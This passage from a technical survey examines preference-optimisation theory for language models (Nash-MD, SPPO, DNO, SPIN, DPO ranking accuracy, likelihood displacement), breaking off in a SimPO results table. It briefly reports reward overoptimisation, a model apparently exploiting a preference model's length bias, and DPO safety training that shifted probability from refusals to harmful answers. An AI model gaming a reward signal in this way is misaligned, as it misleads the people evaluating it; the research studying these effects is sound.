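The regret bounds compare policies by the reward they earn, which makes sense only if some reward explains people's choices. No reward can explain a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Several methods therefore aim for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy always exists for a finite set of responses, and repeated training can provably approach it. But the proofs assume exact updates over every possible response, and often thousands of these updates, while the SPPO and DNO training runs used three to six large, approximate ones.

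### A policy that no other policy beats

Draw one response from policy $\pi$ and another from $\pi'$, and ask which one people prefer. The share who prefer the first, averaged over many draws, is the win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This defines a game in which each player picks a policy and receives its win rate as the payoff. Both players have the same options, so if policies can randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent. If both players use that policy, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

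In the earlier cycle, two-thirds of people prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. Any policy that always gives the same response loses to some other policy two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly 50% against any policy. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores all three responses equally, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. If the reference policy gives *a* 90% of the time and the others 5% each, a policy that always answers *c* beats it 64% of the time.

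Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better. In their example, three groups making up 31%, 34% and 34% of the population have preferences that form a cycle. The equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 34%, 34% and 31%. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward gives the first response every time, and a small change in the group sizes switches it entirely to the second. That contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF gives probabilities of 40%, 27% and 33%.

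If one response beats every other in pairwise comparisons, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if it wins each comparison only 51% of the time.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, starts each round by mixing the current policy with the reference, using a step size $\eta$. It then raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture:

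$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$$

With step sizes that shrink at a set rate, the policy after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game. The bound doesn't grow with the number of possible responses, and it applies to the final policy. Many older algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of all their policies converges, so a developer would have to store every one.

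At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds. For roughly the first 160 rounds, the bound is above 5, which is uninformative because the equilibrium is never more than 5 away from the reference at that β.

The theorem assumes a tabular policy and the exact win rate of every response. The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, samples one response from the policy and one from the mixture, then takes a reinforcement learning step. The mixture is also approximate, since normalising it would require a sum over all responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that the implementation computes the mixture one token at a time instead.

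Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 Large as the judge. In Nash-MD-PG, the model trains against a mixture of itself and the reference, which is the SFT model. The best version gave the reference a weight of 0.125. It beat the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time and won more than half its comparisons with every other model they tested. A model trained only against the reference, with a weight of 1, beat RLHF just 14.8% of the time. They caution that the experiment is meant to illustrate how to implement the method, not to show that it is superior, because RLHF used a different learned model of preferences and they didn't tune each method separately.

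### SPPO

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues, has no fixed reference. Its exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)/\beta}$$

where β now penalises departure from the previous round's policy. They prove that the average policy $\bar\pi$, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each response, approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The theorem requires every update to be realizable and β to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Their proof implies a minimum win rate against any opponent $\pi$:

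$$P(\bar\pi \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\beta}{2}\big(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\big) - \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{T}$$

With β = 10 and 10,000 rounds, the average policy is guaranteed to win at least 46.6% of the time against any opponent whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 10. The experiments used β = 0.001 and three rounds, for which the guaranteed win rate is at most 0.05%.

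The code also departs from the exact update. The update requires the logarithm of a normalising sum, which Wu and colleagues replace with the constant $1/(2\beta)$. The loss for each response is then

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2$$

where $\hat P$ is a win rate estimated from five samples. This is a pointwise loss, so unlike DPO's it pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, instead of only widening the gap between them.

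The constant can be far off. If everyone agrees on a strict ranking of the responses, the correct value at β = 0.001 is about 993, while the code uses 500. The exact update would then raise the probability only of responses with win rates above 99.3%, so a response with a 70% win rate would become much less likely. The code's target for that response is a large increase in probability.

Wu and colleagues reply that the constant acts as a baseline, which reduces noise and needn't be exact. That is right for the first gradient step of a round if the responses are an unbiased sample from the current policy. But the experiments kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five responses.

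In those experiments, SPPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 17.1 to 28.5 in three rounds. In Wu and colleagues' own runs of the baselines, repeated DPO peaked at 24.2 and repeated IPO at 23.8. The theorem, however, concerns win rates under PairRM, the small preference model used in training, and by that measure the third-round IPO model beat the third-round SPPO model. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long responses, which is plausible because the IPO model's responses were longer. If so, the IPO model did better on the theorem's criterion despite being the worse model.

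*RSPO* (2025) raises the related concern that PairRM may be unreliable if several rounds of training take an SPPO policy far from its starting point. The paper proposes restoring a penalty for departing from the original reference policy.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, use the same exact update as SPPO, and likewise rely on convergence of the average policy. They add a guarantee about each round. The exact new policy maximises $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, and keeping the old policy would score ½, so

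$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

They call this monotonic improvement, but each policy is compared only with the one before it. In the cycle, always answering *c* beats always answering *a*, *b* beats *c*, and *a* beats *b*, so three improvements in a row can lead back to the start.

Another theorem bounds the distance between the exact update and an update learned from $N$ comparisons. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the exact update, and the bound includes a coverage coefficient similar to those in the regret bounds.

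The practical version, DNO-Prct, is close to repeated DPO. A stronger model rates several responses from the current policy alongside one of its own, and DPO trains on the pairs with large rating gaps. In the exact loss, a pair with win rates of 75% and 25% has a target probability of 62%, and no pair can exceed 73%. DPO's loss has a target of 100% for every pair. Rosset and colleagues justify using DPO's loss by rescaling the rewards and β together, which leaves the exact update unchanged, and by keeping only large-margin pairs. They also call deploying the average policy unrealistic, and instead choose the best single policy on validation data.

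With GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.

### An independent test of DNO

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented DNO-Prct from its published description and tried it on two other models. The paper reports finding no earlier independent reimplementation. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o, which was also the teacher and the judge.

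| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |

These gains are large, and most of the Llama improvement remained when Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the teacher rating the responses. The 8B model still reached 40.1%. But GPT-4o remained the judge, Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, and the average length of the Mistral model's responses grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

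The results support the training recipe more than the game theory behind it. In separate runs, removing the teacher's own responses cut Llama's score from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO, and removing pairs carried over from earlier rounds cut it from 44.9% to 35.0%. The convergence argument doesn't require the teacher's responses or the carried-over pairs. The theory does rely on sampling responses to each prompt to estimate win rates, but varying the number of samples from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. Tsai and colleagues didn't evaluate the average policy or test whether DNO handles cyclic preferences.

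They also ran SPPO, which performed slightly worse than the released Llama model. They tuned only the learning rate, so they draw no conclusion about SPPO from this result.

### When repeated training converges, oscillates or collapses

A developer who trains in rounds has to decide how much the reference and the labelled responses should follow the current policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse both choices for IPO. They use a fraction α for the reference and a fraction λ for the responses, and prove results about the exact update

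$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{P(y \succ \mu_t)/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed source of responses. Setting α = λ = 1 gives the exact update of SPPO and DNO.

Suppose each majority in a three-way cycle is $\tfrac12 + m$, and that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ are uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but nearby policies circle around it without settling if

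$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

A second theorem guarantees convergence for any preferences and any starting policy when α is small enough and β is large enough. For the two-thirds cycle with λ = 1, the two theorems give these thresholds.

| α | Oscillates if β is below | Certain to converge if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
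| 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| 1 (reference is the last policy) | always oscillates | – |

The last row is consistent with the SPPO theorem, because the average of policies that circle an equilibrium can be close to it. But a developer who deploys the final policy loses the guarantee. Nash-MD avoids this by pulling the policy toward a fixed reference in every round.

When preferences have no cycles, the policy can collapse onto a single response. Chen, He and colleagues prove that this happens at α = 1 if responses can be ranked so that preferences get stronger as responses get further apart in the ranking, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. Suppose there are only two responses, *a* and *b*, 75% of people prefer *a*, and the policy starts by giving each half the time. At β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of *a* by 12. After three rounds, the policy gives *a* 99.9% of the time, compared with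 92% after any number of rounds with a fixed reference. Even if only 51% of people prefer *a*, the policy gives it 99% of the time after 46 rounds. SPPO and DNO are meant to collapse this way, because the equilibrium is to always give the majority's choice.

To test these predictions, Chen, He and colleagues used human ratings from Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset to build preferences among sets of four responses. They obtained 118 cyclic sets and 4,924 with a strong ranking. Larger values of α and smaller values of β produced more oscillation in the cyclic sets and more collapse in the ranked ones. They compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, which can itself create cycles, so these counts don't show how common cycles are. They ran the formula for 3,000 rounds and did not train a language model. In three rounds at β = 0.1 and α = λ = 1, a small deviation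 from the uniform policy in the two-thirds cycle would grow by a factor of only about 2.7, so collapse is the more immediate danger for developers who train for a few rounds.

### SPIN and supervised fine-tuning

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no preference labels. As Wu and colleagues describe it, each round labels human-written responses as winners and the model's own responses as losers, then trains with DPO. By SPIN's theorem, training reaches its global optimum exactly when the model's distribution matches the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$.

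By Pukdee and colleagues' result on independently drawn pairs, SPIN's labels imply the reward $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$. Putting this reward into the formula for DPO's optimum gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\pi_t$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, the ratio is 1 and the policy stays the same. Otherwise it changes, and at β = 1 it reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ in a single round.

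Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum. It minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(p_{\text{data}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

and since the entropy $H(p_{\text{data}})$ doesn't depend on the policy, the minimum is at $\pi = p_{\text{data}}$. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, a model that has finished SFT would gain nothing from SPIN on the same data. The theorem therefore can't explain why SPIN would improve on SFT. An improvement has to come from something outside it, such as SFT stopping short of its optimum, better generalisation from limited data when the model also trains against its own mistakes, or a benchmark that rewards something other than matching the data.

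Tsai and colleagues tried a similar rule in DNO, always marking the teacher's response as the winner. Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 43.9% when they picked the winner by rating. They caution that this isn't a test of SPIN, which uses the SFT data as winners.

The theorem also doesn't show that repeated training converges to the optimum. Under the exact update, each round multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two responses by $1 - 1/\beta$, so the error shrinks only if β is above ½. At β = 0.1, the factor is −9. Suppose the data contains two responses in a 60/40 split and the model starts at 50/50. After one exact round, the model gives the first response 98% of the time, and after two it almost never does. At β = 0.1, SPIN can work only if training stops well before each round's optimum.

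## Do trained models get near the optimum the theorems describe?

Developers normally stop DPO training early, so the policy they release may be far from the one the theorems describe. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this distance in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and found that models rank responses about as poorly after DPO training as before it.

### Ranking accuracy

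Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It compares the policy's own probabilities, while the accuracy that Wills and colleagues analyse compares the ratios of those probabilities to the reference policy's.

The odds formula implies that a perfect optimizer ranks a pair correctly if the reference odds against the preferred response are below $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that meet this condition. Calculating it requires vote shares, so Chen and colleagues used part of the AlpacaFarm dataset, in which several people judged each pair. They set $p$ to about 99.9% for unanimous votes and tried five values of β from 0.01 to 10.

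| Model | Measured | Idealised: lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

Averaging log-probabilities per token to correct for length raised the measured accuracy to 53–54%, while the median idealised value was between 73% and 98%. The gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. Ranking accuracy for models including GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral was also below 60% on most of the five other datasets tested, with or without preference training.

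### How large is the gap?

The idealised figures for whole responses look too high. The lowest one must come from β = 10, where even a 99.9% majority only doubles the reference odds. Zephyr ranked 41.5% of these pairs correctly before DPO, so it could reach 90% only if it had misranked nearly half of all pairs by a factor of less than two. Whole responses rarely have such similar probabilities. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 46.7 in the reference log-odds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If log-odds are normally distributed around zero with that spread, the idealised accuracy is much lower at most values of β.

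| β | 75% majority on every pair | 99.9% majority on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 93% |
| 1 | 51% | 56% |
| 10 | 50% | 51% |

The per-token figures have a different problem. They apply the full effect of the vote to a per-token average, while DPO's optimum applies it once to the whole response.

The gap is probably real for Zephyr, whose official settings include β = 0.01, according to *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). But part of the gap may be a failure to generalise, because the ideal optimizer has access to the votes on the test pairs, whereas the real models probably had to infer them from other data.

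Comparing the models before and after training does not require the idealised figures. DPO barely changed ranking accuracy, raising Zephyr's from 41.5% to 42.1% and Tulu 2's from 41.9% to 42.1%.

### Why the reference model's mistakes persist

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three seeds each. They tracked the ranking of 1,000 training pairs, so the results don't depend on generalisation to unseen pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest. It mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

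Their Theorem 4.1 shows how far the loss must fall to correct a pair. Let $c$ be the logarithm of the reference policy's odds against the preferred response, which is positive when the reference favours the rejected one. Let $d$ be the logarithm of the trained policy's odds in favour of the preferred response. The DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(d + c)\big)$$

The ranking is correct when $d$ is at least zero, which happens exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. Here are the maximum losses for a correct ranking at β = 0.1.

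| $c$ | Reference odds against the preferred response | Loss needed to correct the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 0.00005 |

With the spread that Yang and colleagues measured, about one pair in seven would have a $c$ above 50.

The hardest example that Chen and colleagues list has a $c$ of 457.6 and comes from the end of a conversation about VPN services. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." At β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to correct this ranking. The actual loss averaged 3.05 over three seeds, so training had lowered the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

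This example also shows why a low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily a defect. Any one paragraph is less likely than "You're welcome", even for a model that nearly always writes a paragraph, because there are so many possible paragraphs. Ranking accuracy is still a reasonable way to check whether training gets near the optimum, because the theorems are about the probabilities of whole responses. Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

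IPO's optimum has the same limitation. At zero loss, a model trained with IPO still misranks every pair where the reference model's odds against the preferred response exceed $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, or 148 to 1 at β = 0.1. With the same spread, it would misrank about 46% of pairs.

### Later measurements

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) measured ranking accuracy for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses, the DPO-trained models averaged 53–56%. They scored 90–92% when the better response also had the better style, but only 13–19% when it had the worse style. On UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, they scored 65–82%.

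Low ranking accuracy therefore persists on difficult pairs. It is less clear whether the gap between actual and idealised accuracy persists, because Deng and colleagues don't calculate the idealised value. They also treat whole-response and length-normalised rankings as equivalent, although the two can disagree when the responses differ in length.

Liu, Yu and colleagues changed how much weight DPO gives to pairs that its implied reward ranks incorrectly. More weight produced worse results than ordinary DPO, while less weight raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2 to 54.7. The two changes differed in strength as well as direction, so direction alone may not explain the difference in results. Still, they suggest that putting more weight on correcting rankings need not produce a better model.

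### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as the loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it happens on held-out responses as well as on the training data.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In this example, β = 0.1.

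| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.693 |
| A | 45% | 3% | 52% | 0.585 |
| B | 15% | 1% | 84% | 0.585 |
| C | 0.3% | 0.02% | 99.68% | 0.585 |

Policies A, B and C all multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by ten, so they have the same loss, even though policy C almost always produces a response that no one has compared. Policies can differ in this way at every value of the loss, including the minimum, which is why the minimizer is not unique on finite data.

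The loss allows displacement but doesn't cause it on its own. If every response had its own logit, a gradient step on one pair would raise the preferred response's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely. Displacement on a single pair therefore requires shared parameters, which the tabular proofs exclude.

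Razin and colleagues explain it through the geometry of the network. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying an internal vector $h$, the hidden embedding, by a vector for that token. In a simplified version, $h$ is a single number and the token values are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training has to increase $h$, but this favours "Yes" even more. If the model starts with 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes", increasing $h$ by 2 changes these to 13.5%, 0.1% and 86.4%. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to 126, so the loss has improved, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

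Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" in ten separate runs, each on a single prompt. On average, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Some large drops were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the main gains went to the same word with different capitalisation or spacing.

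They found similar results with IPO, and with models that had not gone through SFT. The explanation from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues relies on earlier SFT on the preferred responses, so it can't account for every case.

### When displacement does harm

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement. Add up the hidden embeddings over each response's tokens to get $H_w$ and $H_l$. The score is

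$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A pair's score is high when the model represents its two responses similarly. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by score, the preferred responses' log-probability rose for low-scoring groups but fell for high-scoring ones, and it fell further as the group's score increased.

Their most worrying result came from safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred refusals, and some of that probability went to harmful answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

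Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented this. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be benign there.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for that. They trained Baichuan2-33B on maths problems with four combinations of preferred and rejected solutions. The table shows average log-probabilities per token before and after DPO, and the share of test answers that GPT-4 judged fully correct, which was 44.5% before DPO.

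| Preferred from | Rejected from | Preferred | Rejected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | Model itself | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Model itself | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Model itself | Weaker model | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Weaker model | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% |

The preferred solutions became less likely only in the first row, which has the best score. The pattern was stronger in the 13-billion-parameter version. The log-probability of its preferred solutions fell by 0.05 per token, which makes a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely, yet its score rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. Displacement by itself is therefore a poor indicator of damage, which depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

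Yan and colleagues attribute DPO's problems to unbalanced gradients. The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ times as large as that for the preferred response's, so it explodes as the rejected response becomes rare. They say reward models avoid this. But the imbalance depends on taking gradients with respect to probabilities. The two gradients are equal and opposite when taken with respect to log-probabilities, which correspond to a reward model's outputs. They also report in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens have similar sizes. In their toy model, the preferred responses became more likely at first and declined only later in a run of 2,000 passes over the data.

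Some developers guard against displacement anyway. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, which penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability below its value under the reference model.

### How developers run and stop training

Yan and colleagues describe a single pass over the data as typical for DPO. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on UltraFeedback, in batches of 128 pairs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The dataset has about 64,000 pairs, so one pass takes about 500 updates. The common Adam optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less per update, so no weight would move by much more than 0.00025 over the whole run.

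There are good reasons to stop training early. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Chen and colleagues trained for five passes over the data had their lowest validation loss after the first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent overoptimization with DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization can begin before the first pass is complete.

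The loss doesn't reliably show when to stop training. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, GPT-4's preference for the model's responses rose and then fell while the held-out loss was still improving. Barla and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher evaluation losses had better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a worse model.

Some developers therefore choose a checkpoint by its performance on tasks. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes DPO runs of 200 or 300 steps, with checkpoints saved every 50 steps and the final model chosen by development-set accuracy. The learning rate, the number of steps and the selection rule all affect the released model, but none of them appears in the theorems about the loss.

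### Does the optimum matter if training stops early?

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and every gap in log-ratios is zero. If a share $p$ of people prefer one response, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to that gap is

$$-\beta\left(p - \tfrac12\right) \text{ for DPO}, \qquad -\frac{2}{\beta}\left(p - \tfrac12\right) \text{ for IPO}$$

At the start of training, the DPO and IPO gradients are both proportional to $p - \tfrac12$, so they push the policy in the same direction at any β. Only the step size differs, and Adam largely cancels that difference. A model stopped soon enough would be nearly the same under either loss, even though DPO's optimum on unanimous votes is infinite and IPO's is finite.

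β also plays a different role at this stage. A larger β brings DPO's optimum closer to the reference, but with plain gradient descent it makes the first steps larger. Early on, the learning rate and the number of steps do most of the work of keeping the policy near the reference, which the theorems assign to the KL penalty.

The optimum still partly shows where training is heading. Once the gap on a pair reaches 5 at β = 0.1, IPO stops widening it, while DPO's push to widen it is still 76% as strong as at the start. Real runs can easily reach a gap of 5, which is only 0.05 per token if it comes from one 100-token response. One pass is also enough for β to matter. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DPO's win rate after a single pass was far lower at β = 0.005 than at β = 0.05, as one would expect if the lower β let the policy move much further from the reference. Theorem 4.1 also explains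 why the pairs that trained models rank correctly are mostly those that the reference model already ranked correctly.

But the loss specifies only which way the odds between compared responses should move. Those odds can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, as in the refusal experiment, or while the model's responses get worse overall. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, ranking accuracy and the loss kept improving after the win rate started to fall, so the responses got worse as the model moved closer to the optimum.

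## Did the claimed advantages replicate?

Most of the claimed advantages did not replicate. When other researchers tested the published losses under a shared protocol, the methods with optimality theorems did no better than DPO overall, and some did much worse. SimPO and ORPO, which have no optimality proof, led some tests and did badly in others.

### Theorems for EXO, NCA, Cal-DPO and robust DPO

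The tests include IPO, KTO and SPPO, whose theorems appear in earlier sections, and four more methods with a theoretical case behind them.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduces EXO. RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as the derivation of $\pi^*$ showed, and EXO does the same. According to the paper, DPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ instead. Both are zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so the direction matters only if the policy can't represent $\pi^*$. DPO's divergence is large if the policy rarely gives a response that $\pi^*$ often gives, so a limited policy spreads out to cover all such responses. EXO's is large if the policy gives responses that $\pi^*$ avoids, so a limited policy concentrates on some of the good ones. DPO and RLHF behaved this way in Shi and colleagues' example of a restricted policy.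 The EXO paper reports that EXO performed better than both DPO and PPO.

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) constrain the level of each log-ratio, which DPO leaves free. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for $\log\rho_\theta$ of the preferred and rejected responses. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\beta u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta u_l)$$

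$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u_w - u_l) + \Big(u_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(u_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Let $p_+$ be a response's probability among the winners and $\bar p$ its probability among all labelled responses. With unlimited data, NCA's loss is lowest when each response's log-ratio $u$ satisfies $\beta u = \log(p_+/\bar p)$. If the pairs come from the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy is therefore the distribution of winners, which you would get by sampling two responses from the reference policy and keeping the one a labeler prefers. For example, if only two responses are possible, the reference policy gives each half the time, and 60% of labelers prefer one of them, then the optimal policy gives that one 55% of the time. If β is below 1, the log-ratios that minimize the loss would require probabilities that sum to more than 1, so no policy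 can reach them all.

Cal-DPO's squared terms set a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the winner's log-ratio and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the loser's. If a response wins a share $B$ of its comparisons, a log-ratio of $(B - \tfrac12)/\beta$ minimizes its average squared error from those targets. This gives the same gaps between responses' log-ratios as IPO's optimum.

Fixing the level solves part of the finite-data problem. In the earlier example, with four equally likely responses and one vote for *a* over *b*, Cal-DPO's loss at β = 0.5 is lowest when *a* has 72% of the probability and *b* has 9%. That leaves about 20% for *c* and *d* together, whereas IPO's loss can reach zero with *d* at 95%.

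A distributionally robust version of DPO minimises the highest average DPO loss over all datasets within some distance of the recorded one. Keeping that maximum low guarantees a low average DPO loss on every such dataset, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of responses.

### SimPO and ORPO

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a margin γ. Meng, Xia and Chen justify this on practical grounds. They argue that a model generates text according to its own probabilities, so training should rank responses by those probabilities and not by ratios to a reference model.

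Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, which comes from *ORPO* (2024), also has no reference policy. Let $p$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and $o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the corresponding log-odds. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, so ORPO can train a pretrained model in a single stage. The ORPO paper argues that using a ratio of probabilities instead of odds would suppress the rejected responses too strongly while the model is still learning the task. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework for combining improvements in preference optimization, points out that ORPO normalises for length, as SimPO does.

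### SimPO's own comparison

The SimPO paper is the source of the method's claimed gains, and it is also a useful test of the older methods because Meng and colleagues tuned each baseline. The "base" models below went through SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. The "Instruct" models started from released chat models and were trained on their own responses. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

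| Method | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
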